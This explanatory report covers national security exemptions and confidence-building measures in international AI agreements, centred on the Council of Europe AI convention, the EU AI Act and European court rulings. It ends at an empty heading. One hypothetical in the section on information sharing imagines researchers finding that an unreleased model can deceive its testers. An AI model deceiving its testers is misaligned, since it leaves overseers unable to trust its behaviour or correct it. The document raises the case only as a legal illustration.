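# National security exemptions and confidence-building measures in international AI agreements

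## What security exemptions and confidence-building measures are

A government wants to hear quickly when a rival's AI system fails in a dangerous way, for instance when air-defence software starts to mistake airliners for missiles, but it will not reveal its own military systems in return. If an international AI agreement requires full openness, few of the states with the most to report will join, but if it exempts armies and intelligence services entirely, it may not cover the failures that other states most need to know about.

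A security exemption is a treaty clause that frees a state from some or all of its duties where its national security or defence is at stake. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, such as a notification, data exchange, visit or hotline, that lowers the risk of one state misreading another without limiting anyone's forces. States and scholars disagree about whether one agreement can both let states withhold information through exemptions and have them share some of it through CBMs.

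### How a treaty binds a state

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets rules for making treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. States usually take on a treaty's duties in stages. Negotiators settle the text, and representatives sign it. Where the treaty requires ratification, signing shows that the state is willing to continue the process, as the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains, but does not yet commit it to the treaty. The time between signature and ratification lets a government win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. The state then consents to the treaty's duties by ratifying it. A state that did not sign can often join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

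Even then, the duties may not have started. Most treaties enter into force on terms set in their own text, often a set time after a fixed number of states have ratified or acceded, according to the Samoa Ombudsman's *Key definitions* (2022). Until then, a signatory's only obligation is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that obligation ends if it makes clear that it will not join. A government that has signed an AI agreement would not have to file any incident reports the agreement requires until it enters into force.

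States can also attach a reservation when they sign or ratify a treaty. A reservation is a unilateral statement that excludes or changes certain provisions for that state alone, so a government that failed to negotiate a security exemption can try to add one for itself. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* bars a reservation if the treaty prohibits it, if the treaty permits only specified others, or if it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

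A political declaration can look much like a treaty, but it creates no duties under international law. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on such texts. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the working definition used by the Commission's drafting committee: a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effect under international law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect legal effects, since a non-binding agreement may still help a court interpret a treaty or be binding under a country's domestic law.

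The United States has already developed a text of this kind for military AI. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) reported that 32 states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023, and quoted a description of it as "non-legally binding guidelines". Such a declaration needs no security exemption because it imposes no legal duties. This may be partly why states accept a declaration about their armed forces more readily than a treaty on the same subject.

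### How drafters write an exemption

Suppose an AI treaty requires each party to report within three days any serious failure of advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them. A defence ministry then finds that a model it uses to plan supply routes has been giving operators false figures. Whether the government must report this depends on the wording of the treaty's national security exemption.

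They may have chosen a scope exclusion, which places an activity outside the treaty from the start:

> This Agreement does not apply to AI systems used for national defence.

Article 5 then does not apply to the supply model, so the government does not have to file a report or explain why it hasn't. Another party could at most dispute that the model serves national defence.

Or they may have written an exception, which leaves the activity inside the treaty but excuses a breach when stated conditions hold:

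> A Party may depart from Article 5 where this is necessary to protect its essential security interests.

In this case the duty to report applies, so a government that stays silent needs a justification. Total silence may not have been necessary if the government could have described the fault without naming the base.

A small change of wording turns this exception into a self-judging clause:

> A Party may depart from Article 5 where it considers this necessary to protect its essential security interests.

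The words "it considers" leave the decision to the state itself. Drafters can also add them to a scope exclusion, for example by excluding any system that a party "considers" vital to its defence.

Bartels and Paddeu (2020), editors of a collection on exceptions in international law, use a mosquito to illustrate the difference between scope and exception. A rule against killing people does not apply to mosquitoes, so killing one is outside its scope. The rule does apply to killing an attacker, but an exception for self-defence may make that killing lawful. Drafters can in principle get the same result by limiting a rule's scope or by adding an exception, but the choice has practical effects, above all on who has to prove what. Typically, a state that relies on an exception must show that its conditions are met, while a state that complains of a breach must show that the treaty applies. Treaties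 and tribunals can divide these burdens differently.

Sartor, one of the contributors Bartels and Paddeu discuss, observes that the reason for a scope limit tends to come from the rule's purpose, while the reason for an exception tends to come from elsewhere. The law of homicide does not cover mosquitoes because it exists to protect people. By this test, a defence exclusion is a poor fit as a scope limit in a treaty meant to warn of dangerous AI failures. A military failure can be as dangerous as a civilian one, and the reason for excluding it is secrecy, which is unrelated to the danger. The exclusion would fit better in a treaty on consumer protection, for example.

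Lawyers disagree on the labels. Viñuales (2016), in *Seven Ways of Escaping a Rule*, lists seven legal techniques where most people would see one or two. *Permission to Act* (2020) argues that the security exceptions in trade and investment treaties are permissions, which limit how far the treaty's commands extend. On that reading, a government that properly relies on the second clause above has committed no breach and needs no excuse.

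According to *If the State Considers* (Schill and Briese, 2009), a self-judging clause lets a state opt out of an obligation unilaterally, on grounds assessed mainly from that state's point of view. Because treaties exist to secure cooperation, Schill and Briese hold that a state has this discretion only if the text grants it, usually with phrases like "if the state considers" or "in the state's opinion". *Self-judgment in international law* (Eichberger, 2024) calls this explicit self-judgment. States sometimes also claim implicit self-judgment, on the ground that a matter is too important for anyone else to decide.

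A government will sign a treaty more readily if a security exemption lets it get out of its commitments under pressure. Its partners get a treaty they might not otherwise have had, but they risk the government using the exemption whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient. The size of that risk depends on whether a court may still decide if the state acted in good faith. Schill and Briese think it may, but some governments disagree.

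### What counts as a confidence-building measure

Confidence-building measures, in the standard disarmament definition, are "planned procedures to prevent hostilities", avert escalation, reduce military tension and build mutual trust. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Puscas (2024) sorts existing measures by what states are expected to do. Transparency measures include exchanges of information about policies and activities, notifications of risky events, and visits. Cooperation measures include points of contact, consultations and help for states with less technical capacity. Under constraint measures, states refrain from something, such as holding military exercises above a certain size.

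Confidence-building measures began in the military, and states have since adopted them in other fields, as Dominioni (2026) notes in a paper on cybersecurity. For AI, the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) mentions voluntary declarations, incident notification, communication channels and shared technical terms. The board expects such measures to remain incremental and non-binding in the near term.

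The term CBM is sometimes used broadly. The UN's repository of military CBMs has one category for observation and verification and another for military constraints, so a limit on troop exercises counts as a CBM there. For AI, it helps to distinguish CBMs from limits and verification, because governments that readily accept one may refuse another. If two states each use AI to detect incoming missiles, notifying each other before large tests of the software is a CBM. A mutual promise that no software will order a launch without a human decision is a limit. Allowing inspectors to visit the command posts to see whether a human does decide is verification, meaning procedures by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreed rule.

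A CBM in this narrow sense is much easier to agree on because it doesn't require anyone to give up a weapon or program. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), the first paper in the same UNIDIR project, stresses that CBMs need not restrict a country's development of AI. It also says that CBMs cannot replace binding treaties, that they are hard to verify because they are voluntary, and that states may apply them selectively or use them to deceive.

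Confidence-building measures are voluntary, but the UNIDIR experts Puscas consulted for the later study pointed out that states had met stern political reactions when they abruptly dropped long-standing practices. After years of regular reports, other governments expect them to continue.

CBMs can also be part of a treaty. If the treaty makes notification compulsory, as the invented Article 5 does, the security exemption determines which notifications a state may withhold. A broad self-judging clause would make notification nearly voluntary again.

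### Why AI is hard to place

All these clauses assume that someone can tell a military system from a civilian one. This is easy with a missile but harder with AI. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe AI as a general-purpose technology, more like the computer or the internal combustion engine than a missile.

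A dual-use AI system serves both civilian and security purposes. For example, the same model could summarise patient records in a hospital and intercepted messages in an intelligence agency. A treaty exclusion for systems "developed for" defence would not exempt the agency's copy, because a company developed the model for the general market. An exclusion for systems "used for" defence would exempt the agency's copy but not the hospital's, although the two are identical. If the agency discovered that the model could be tricked into leaking whatever it reads, the hospital's copy would have the same flaw. Under a broad exclusion, the agency's government would not have to tell anyone about the flaw, because the agency found it during exempt work.

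Drafters could write the exemption to cover information instead of systems, so that a state must report the flaw but may withhold where and how its agencies found it. This does not help when describing the flaw would reveal the secret, as it would for a weakness that the agency hopes to exploit in other countries' systems.

Trained models are also hard to monitor by counting them. Inspectors can count missiles and measure silos, but a model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy in minutes, and the number of copies shows little about what the model can do or what its owner uses it for. Horowitz and Scharre warn that as military capability moves into software, governments may find it harder to judge one another's strength and so miscalculate more often. They also say that AI that collects and analyses intelligence might instead make military power easier to see. Even then, intelligence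 is a poor basis for a treaty, because a state can rarely show the evidence to the other parties.

Private firms build most advanced AI, but treaties bind states. A government can report only what it knows, so a duty to warn other states achieves little unless domestic law requires developers to tell their own government first. The United Nations report notes that industry plays a central role and that existing CBMs, largely designed for dealings between states, do not always suit other actors. It also lists questions that drafters of CBMs for military AI would have to settle early: whether the measures should address safety risks, security risks or both; which actors they apply to; and what outcomes they should prevent.

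### Four positions

Proposals for dealing with these difficulties fall into four broad positions.

- Leave national security out of AI agreements, as the Council of Europe's convention on AI largely does, so that states will accept binding rules for everything else.
- Keep security uses inside the agreement and allow only narrow exceptions, which a court or tribunal can review.
- Start with shared information and postpone limits, on the ground, which Horowitz and Scharre also take, that every country has an interest in preventing a war nobody intended.
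- Set limits that bind military and intelligence programmes as well, because some of the worst dangers may arise there.

States could exchange information through confidence-building measures (CBMs) now and negotiate limits later, but in practice the two compete for the same diplomatic effort. Puscas found this in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where some states insisted that CBMs must not replace a binding instrument and others treated them as a worthwhile goal in their own right.

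Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can help to answer. One is how far an exemption reaches when a dual-use system is involved, and who decides. Those who would exclude national security can accept a broad exemption that each state interprets for itself, while those who want judicial review cannot. Another question is what outsiders can check without seeing secrets. Under managed access, inspection rules let the host shield sensitive items while still showing that it complies. If this works for AI, limits on military programmes become more realistic. If it does not, information-sharing may be the most that states can achieve.

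The case for starting with information sharing depends heavily on whether voluntary measures hold in a crisis, when a government has the strongest reasons to stay silent and its rival most needs to hear from it. An incident channel is a standing line for warnings about AI, such as the new one between the United States and China. Any such channel needs a notification trigger, which is the condition that obliges or invites a state to send a warning. If the trigger is actual harm, the warning may come too late to help. If it is any unexpected behaviour, officials could receive too many reports of trivial faults, and a state that reported faithfully would reveal a lot about its systems.

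## The case for leaving national security out of AI agreements

A government may want national security left out of an AI agreement because it thinks a treaty covering hospitals, courts, police forces and companies is worth having, and that too few states would join if the treaty also opened their armies and intelligence services to outside review. It can hold this view without believing that military and intelligence AI is safe.

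The main example is the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) calls the convention the first binding international treaty on AI. The convention requires each party to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must adopt measures on transparency and accountability, set up independent oversight, and report to a Conference of the Parties. These duties apply to public authorities and to private firms working for them. For other firms, each party may either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures".

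### Why governments want an exemption

In 2020, before drafting began, the Council of Europe's preparatory committee published a study of possible treaties on AI. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the study gave three advantages of a treaty limited to broad principles: it would avoid detailed rules that might be premature, avoid rigid ones that might obstruct innovation, and make states more willing to be bound. The last advantage also supports a security exemption. Without one, a country's intelligence services might persuade its government not to ratify, and its police and welfare offices would then escape the treaty's rules as well.

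The need for secrecy conflicts most clearly with the duty to tell people how AI has affected them. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) would have required states to record how they used an AI system and, where appropriate, give the people affected enough information to contest it. Article 14 of the final convention keeps a similar duty. Suppose an intelligence service uses a model to pick out possible spies from travel records. Telling suspects about the model's result would warn them, and explaining the result might reveal which records the service can read. The draft allowed necessary and proportionate restrictions, but the service would then have had to justify its silence, which can itself reveal sensitive information. The problem is worse when a treaty requires warnings to other governments, since reporting a fault in the travel model would reveal to a rival that the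 model exists.

Governments also regard security as their own business. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) notes that, under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Similarly, the Council of Europe's founding statute places defence matters outside the organisation's scope, and the AI convention reuses that wording. This is a good reason for a human rights organisation not to write rules for weapons software. But the limit does not apply to arms-control negotiators, and it is no reason for every other body to avoid the subject.

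The last argument for leaving national security out is that other international law still applies. According to the convention's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), the treaty creates no new human rights but helps parties apply those they have already accepted. An exempt intelligence service must therefore still obey the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and, if its state is a party, the European Convention on Human Rights. Any interference with those rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The report adds that international law also covers AI in national defence, even though the AI convention does not.

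On this reading, an exemption removes a layer of procedure but leaves the underlying rights in place. That reasonably answers concerns about unlawful surveillance, although human rights lawyers doubt that it works in practice. It does much less to reassure a government worried about faults in a neighbour's missile-warning software, because human rights treaties mainly govern how a state treats people and set out no process for telling another government that a dangerous system has failed.

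### What the convention exempts

Under Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe convention, a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though it may choose to. The clause includes an understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention without conditions.

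Both clauses are scope exclusions, whereas trade treaties more often use exceptions for this purpose. Neither clause is worded as self-judging, but the convention does not define national security or give any court the power to do so. Parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

Under paragraph 32 of the Explanatory Report, the security exemption applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity, but only "if and insofar" as the activity relates to national security. If an intelligence service hires a company to build and run its translation model, the company's work is exempt too. But the convention still covers a dual-use system to the extent that its users intend it for other purposes. If a hospital and an intelligence agency run identical copies of a model, the convention covers the hospital's use but not the agency's. It also covers ordinary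 police work, even when that work concerns threats to public security, unless national security is at stake.

This test works once a system is in use, but it is harder to apply while a company is still training a general-purpose model that it hopes to sell to everyone. Japan raised this problem in September 2022, in comments included in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022), which the civil liberties group Statewatch later published. Because AI is generally dual-use, Japan questioned whether anyone could sharply separate intended applications at the design and development stage. It also asked what "national defence" meant, given that "national security" is broader. The final convention uses both terms without defining them.

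The difference matters because the dual-use rule appears only in the commentary on national security, and paragraph 36, on defence, has no equivalent. A hospital's use of a model is hardly a defence matter just because an army uses the same model, so the result for the hospital should be the same even without the rule. The result is less clear for a satellite network that carries both military and civilian traffic. A government could argue that everything about the AI running the network is a matter "relating to" national defence, and the report has no "if and insofar" wording on defence that critics could cite in response.

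Critics could not rely too heavily on the report, because by its own terms it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Stoyanova argues that it still carries weight under the Vienna Convention, because states negotiated and adopted it together with the treaty. A party that treated all its dual-use systems as exempt would contradict the understanding the negotiators recorded, but it could argue that it had not violated the treaty's text.

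### How the exemption entered the treaty

Besides the Council of Europe's members, the European Union and 11 non-member states took part in the negotiations: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay, Argentina, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. China and Russia did not take part. According to the Explanatory Report, 68 representatives of civil society and industry were observers.

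The published drafts show that the exemption for national security arrived late.

| Text | National security | National defence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | No exclusion; limits on some rights if necessary and proportionate | Outside the treaty |
| July 2023 | No exclusion; only limits that existing law already allows | Same rule as for security |
| December 2023 | Four competing clauses | Outside the treaty |
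| May 2024 (final) | Parties need not apply the treaty | Outside the treaty |

The committee's chair and secretariat prepared the January draft. According to the notes to the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)*, they also wrote the July draft's scope article, which the negotiators had not yet discussed. The clauses exempting security first appeared in the December draft, which recorded the outcome of the negotiators' second reading. This suggests that the exemption came from the delegations rather than the chair.

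The Council of Europe's December 2023 *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* offered four options, covering nearly every kind of national security clause available. Two excluded AI that protects "essential" national security interests from the treaty's scope, and both mentioned foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence. A third was self-judging, preserving a party's ability to take the measures "that it determines are necessary" for its security. The fourth was an exception that let a party restrict the treaty's provisions if the AI activities were necessary to protect essential security interests and complied with international law.

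Negotiators chose a scope exclusion and then widened it. They dropped the word "essential" and changed activities "to protect" security to activities "related to the protection of" security, which could cover an intelligence agency's recruitment software as well as its surveillance tools. The December exclusions also applied only "if" the activities complied with international law, so an agency that broke human rights law would arguably have lost its exemption. The final text replaces "if" with "with the understanding that", which a government could read as a statement of what the parties expect, with no penalty for failing to comply. However, states that wanted an express right to judge for themselves did not get one.

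It is hard to say which governments wanted what. Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat for the preparatory documents and learned that they are closed to the public, including the states' positions. The Council of Europe has kept such records confidential since the 1960s. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the United States also asked for drafting sessions without civil society groups so that countries' positions would not become public.

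The best-documented supporter of a security exclusion is the European Commission, the EU's executive. Babická and Giacomin, in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, report that the Commission lobbied to exclude AI systems developed exclusively for national security and defence, in line with the EU's own AI Act. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* gives the same account. Babická and Giacomin also cite media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted the treaty limited to public authorities and firms acting for them, but that was a separate dispute and does not show that these countries led the push for a security exclusion.

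The final clause omits "exclusively", the word the Commission preferred. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* traces the security exemptions to the Commission's effort to match the AI Act, yet describes them as much broader than those in the Act. Most likely, the Commission first sought exemptions and other delegations wanted broader ones, but this cannot be confirmed because the records are closed.

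### Whether parties must still share what they learn

The Council of Europe convention also contains something close to a confidence-building measure. Under Article 25(2), parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, expressly including risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. The word "shall" makes this a duty, though "as appropriate" gives each party wide discretion in how to carry it out.

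Whether the duty to exchange information applies to exempt activities depends on a comparison with the treaty's third exclusion, in Article 3(3), which covers research on AI systems not yet available for use. That exclusion begins "Without prejudice to Article 13 and Article 25, paragraph 2", so the duty still applies to such research. Paragraph 35 of the Explanatory Report confirms this. If researchers discover that an unreleased model can deceive the people testing it, their government may still have to share the finding, although most of the treaty does not apply to their work.

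The clauses on security and defence contain no such words. Since the drafters preserved the duty for research but not in these nearby clauses, the natural reading is that it does not bind a party in its exempt activities. Article 3(3) does not preserve the duty for military research either, because the defence clause separately excludes that research from the treaty.

A party could still share such information voluntarily, since Article 3(2) only removes the obligation to apply the treaty. The EU has made this less likely. In its July 2025 draft decision on joining the treaty, the Council of the European Union wrote that the Commission, which speaks for the Union in the Conference of the Parties, should "refrain from discussing or taking any position on" security-related AI activities there, because they are the member states' responsibility. Member states could still raise the matter with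 other governments elsewhere.

Information about a shared flaw is harder to classify. Suppose an intelligence agency finds that a model it uses leaks data, and hospitals use the same model. The leak threatens patients' privacy and the convention covers the hospitals' use, so one could argue that Article 25(2) covers information about the flaw and that the agency may withhold only how it found the flaw. The agency's government could answer that the testing was a security activity and that the results are therefore exempt too. The text supports either reading. Even under the first reading, another party would struggle to prove that sharing the information had been "appropriate".

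For a future AI agreement, the research clause may be the more useful precedent. It exempts an activity from nearly the whole treaty but keeps the duty to pass on warnings. Drafters could give a security exemption the same opening words. States would then probably insist on a right to withhold operational details, but by default they would have to report dangerous flaws.

### How the EU and the United Nations draw the line

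The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the sale and use of AI within the Union. The Council of the European Union summarises Article 2(3) as excluding AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for national security purposes", whatever type of entity is involved. The same exclusion applies to military and defence purposes.

In simple cases the two tests give the same result. An agency that uses its own copy of a model only for intelligence work is exempt under both the Act and the convention, and a hospital is exempt under neither. The tests give different results when one system serves both security and other purposes. For example, the police might use an airport's face-recognition system to look for wanted criminals while the security service uses it to follow suspected spies. The system does not serve security exclusively, so on a plain reading the Act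 applies to it. Under the convention, the government must apply the treaty's rules to the police searches but need not apply them to the security service's searches. A government might reply that the Act, too, should treat each use separately, but the word "exclusively" makes that argument harder to win.

The Act's wording also matters more for developers. A company that sells a general-purpose model to both hospitals and intelligence agencies has not placed it on the market exclusively for security, so it still has duties under the Act. This stricter rule governs inside the EU, because the EU will implement the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. The convention permits the stricter rule, since Article 22 lets any party grant wider protection than the treaty requires.

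The United Nations handles military and non-military AI separately. In 2025 its member states agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. Both deal only with non-military AI. Military AI has separate forums. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), written for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, surveys them. A group of government experts in Geneva discusses autonomous weapons, the General Assembly has taken up military AI more widely, and a series of summits known as REAIM addresses the responsible use of military AI.

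This division of labour strengthens the case for exemptions, because another agreement may cover a subject that one leaves out. How much depends on what the other forums achieve. States have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but Bruun and colleagues found that in 2025 they still disagreed about which weapons the talks should cover and whether new rules were needed. Forty-two states said they were ready to negotiate an instrument, while others held that existing law was enough. The expert group works by consensus, so a few governments can delay it indefinitely.

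Intelligence work may have no forum of its own. An international scientific panel with a non-military remit might be able to consider a civilian spy agency's model, which is not military in the ordinary sense, but few governments would submit one. The talks on autonomous weapons cover such a model only if it selects or attacks targets. A dangerous flaw that an intelligence agency discovered could therefore fall outside the Council of Europe's convention and have no obvious place in the UN's discussions.

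### Whether the exemption has brought states in

The convention has been slow to gain ratifications. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

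The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU does not count toward those three because it is not a member state. Even if four more signatories had ratified the day after the register's October count, the treaty's waiting period of at least three months would have delayed its start until 1 February 2027.

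The EU's internal rules make the threshold harder to reach. The Council of the European Union holds that only the Union should become a party, because the subject falls within the Union's exclusive powers. The EU's 27 members are also members of the Council of Europe, so the three ratifications must come from the other 19 unless the EU changes its position. Fifteen of those 19 have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The EU's fallback is for the Commission to propose that its member states join as well if the Union cannot obtain 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties.

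The list of signatories gives the participation argument some support. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have all signed, and several of them have large intelligence services that a treaty without an exemption would have covered. But signing commits a state to very little, and none of the five has ratified. It is also impossible to tell how much the exemption contributed, because the treaty also lets governments decide how far to regulate private companies, which the United States reportedly cared about a great deal. More than two years after the signing ceremony, something other than security is evidently keeping governments from ratifying, since the exemption should have removed that obstacle.

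Hoxtell expects the treaty to be less effective because it leaves out national security uses and most private-sector activity. Governments might accept a less effective treaty if it brought in the states with the most powerful systems, but the convention has not been a test of whether an exemption would attract China. Under Article 31, a state that took no part in drafting can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if all existing parties agree to invite it.

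## The case for narrow exemptions that courts can review

Human rights treaties already let governments limit rights for national security, but each limit needs its own justification. A good reason to tap one suspect's phone in secret does not entitle a security service to tap everyone's. Critics of the Council of Europe's AI convention wanted it to take the same approach. A security service with good grounds could then have set aside a particular duty, such as telling people that a model had assessed them, while its other duties continued to apply.

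The Conference of INGOs (CINGO), which represents non-governmental organisations within the Council of Europe, put this view to the negotiators in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, which offered two options. The treaty could leave out national security, so that national courts would weigh it against human rights under existing law, or it could mention security only as a ground for restrictions that have a clear basis in law and are necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which represented the conference in the talks, lists seven other observer groups that endorsed the statement, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch.

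CINGO argued mainly that the AI convention should be consistent with the European Convention on Human Rights, which names national security as a ground for restricting rights such as privacy and free expression. The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces that convention, leaves governments some discretion but does not accept blanket exceptions. Since the AI convention only helps states apply existing rights, CINGO saw no reason for it to have a wider exemption than the treaty that protects those rights.

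### What the Parliamentary Assembly proposed

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of national parliamentarians, gives opinions on draft treaties but cannot change them. On 18 April 2024 it backed much of what CINGO wanted, by 66 votes to none according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. PACE's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) proposed replacing both scope exclusions with a single exception, under which a party "may restrict the application of the provisions" of the treaty if its AI activities are necessary to protect national security or defence and comply with international law. Governments kept the exclusions when they adopted the treaty the following month.

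In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, the Assembly's rapporteur, Ævarsdóttir (2024), argued that the limit on defence matters in the Council of Europe's statute does not extend to national security, and that even military activities remain subject to human rights treaties when they interfere with people's rights. She also noted that parties must report on how they deal with private companies but not on exempt security work. Other parties may therefore never learn how widely a government uses the exemption.

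However, the Assembly's wording has a weakness in that it requires the AI activity to be necessary but does not clearly require the restriction to be necessary. If a counter-terrorism model were vital to a country's security, the government could argue on that basis that it may stop testing the model for bias, even though testing would do no harm. Ævarsdóttir suggested that the treaty's explanatory report could spell out the usual test for restrictions, which would have narrowed this gap.

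Her report describes another compromise. Campaigners wrote to Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should seek an exception for itself instead of asking every other country to give up safeguards. Other states would then have seen which duties the United States had declined. But the treaty allows only one kind of reservation, for federal states, so negotiators would have had to relax that rule.

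### How the human rights test works

*Legal regulation on the use of artificial intelligence for national security purposes* (Jurić, 2024) sets out the questions that the European Court of Human Rights asks when a government restricts privacy or free expression. Suppose an interior ministry obtains airline booking records and uses a model to score each arriving passenger for possible links to terrorism. Passengers with high scores go on a watch-list, and border guards take them aside for questioning. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) reports a similar system in France, where authorities have used risk assessments supplied by the company Idemia since 2016 to flag travellers by their routes or payment methods.

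The court would first ask whether the watch-list interferes with a right. It very probably does. In *Shimovolos v. Russia* (2011) the court found that a police database of a person's train and air journeys interfered with private life, and in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) it found the same of facial recognition. Handling personal data does not always amount to interference. In *Mehmedovic v. Switzerland* (2019) the court found none, because investigators had gathered only sparse information about the applicant, and by chance. The watch-list is far more extensive and is deliberate, since it draws on every passenger's bookings.

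The government would then have to satisfy four requirements.

Legislation must authorise the watch-list clearly enough for people to foresee how the authorities may use their data. A general power to "protect the border" would probably be too vague. The law could instead set out which records the ministry may use, for what purpose and for how long, without disclosing the scoring formula.

**Legitimate aim.** Preventing terrorism qualifies, since the European Convention lists national security as a permitted aim. Governments rarely have trouble with this requirement.

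**Necessity.** The ministry needs to show that scoring every passenger achieves something a less intrusive measure would not. If checking names against a list of known suspects finds the same people, the model is unnecessary.

**Proportionality** requires that the benefit justify the harm. Suppose ten million passengers arrive in a year and 100 of them are dangerous. If the model catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, it flags about 10,000 innocent people, and fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is dangerous. Asking them a few extra questions at the desk might still be proportionate, but refusing them entry on the score alone would be much harder to defend.

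In practice, the Strasbourg court considers necessity and proportionality together when deciding whether a measure is "necessary in a democratic society". In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), it also held that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technologies bears "special responsibility" for balancing their benefits against private life.

The same reasoning applies to each duty in an AI treaty. The ministry may have a good reason not to tell passengers their scores, because knowing them would help a terrorist avoid the next check. But that does not justify failing to keep records, which can stay secret, or shutting out independent inspectors, who can hold security clearances. Under Article 3(2) of the AI convention, by contrast, a government need not apply any of these duties to the watch-list if the list relates to national security.

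A passenger who never learns of the list cannot easily complain about it. The Strasbourg court has partly dealt with this problem in cases on secret surveillance. Under *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), people can sometimes bring a case without proving that the authorities watched them. The court considers whether the law could affect them and whether their country offers an effective remedy, and it scrutinises the law more closely if there is none. When Jurić wrote, however, the court had not ruled on AI used for national security, so it was uncertain how the court would treat a model's error rate or training data.

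### What the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2020

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law and is separate from the Strasbourg court, has ruled on governments' claims that security measures fall outside its reach. British, French and Belgian courts asked it about laws that made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications, such as whom they had contacted and from where, or pass those records to the authorities.

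On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) gave two judgments, *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*. Several governments had argued that the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications did not apply, because the laws at issue protected national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), the Court rejected this argument and held that the directive covered the duties these laws imposed on companies.

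Jurić points out that one article of the directive excludes state security activities, but another lets states restrict certain rights to protect national security. If every security measure were already outside the directive, states would not need the power to restrict those rights. The Court resolved this difficulty by looking at who processes the data. The directive applies when a state makes private companies process data for it, but not when state agencies process the data themselves without placing duties on companies.

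Having decided that the directive applied, the Court considered how far states could depart from it. They could not require companies to send everyone's data to intelligence agencies, or to store everyone's data as a routine precaution, because most of the people affected have no connection with any threat. But the Court allowed several measures under conditions:

| Measure | Main conditions |
|---|---|
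| Storing everyone's traffic and location data | A serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable; a time limit; binding review |
| Automated analysis of everyone's data | A serious threat of the same kind |
| Collecting a person's data in real time | A valid reason to suspect involvement in terrorism; prior review, or prompt review in urgent cases |
| Storing data on chosen groups or areas | Objective, non-discriminatory criteria; a time limit |

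The reviewer can be a court or an independent administrative body whose decisions are binding. A government can extend an order to store everyone's data if the threat continues.

These judgments are the best evidence that courts can review security measures without abolishing them. Privacy International, which brought the British case, reports in *CJEU Bulk Challenge* that a UK tribunal later declared the country's rules on bulk communications data incompatible with EU law. Yet a government facing a serious terrorist threat may still have companies store everyone's records. Some privacy campaigners would object to such a broad power, but it suggests that an exemption courts can review need not leave governments helpless in an emergency.

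### Whether the AI Act conflicts with those judgments

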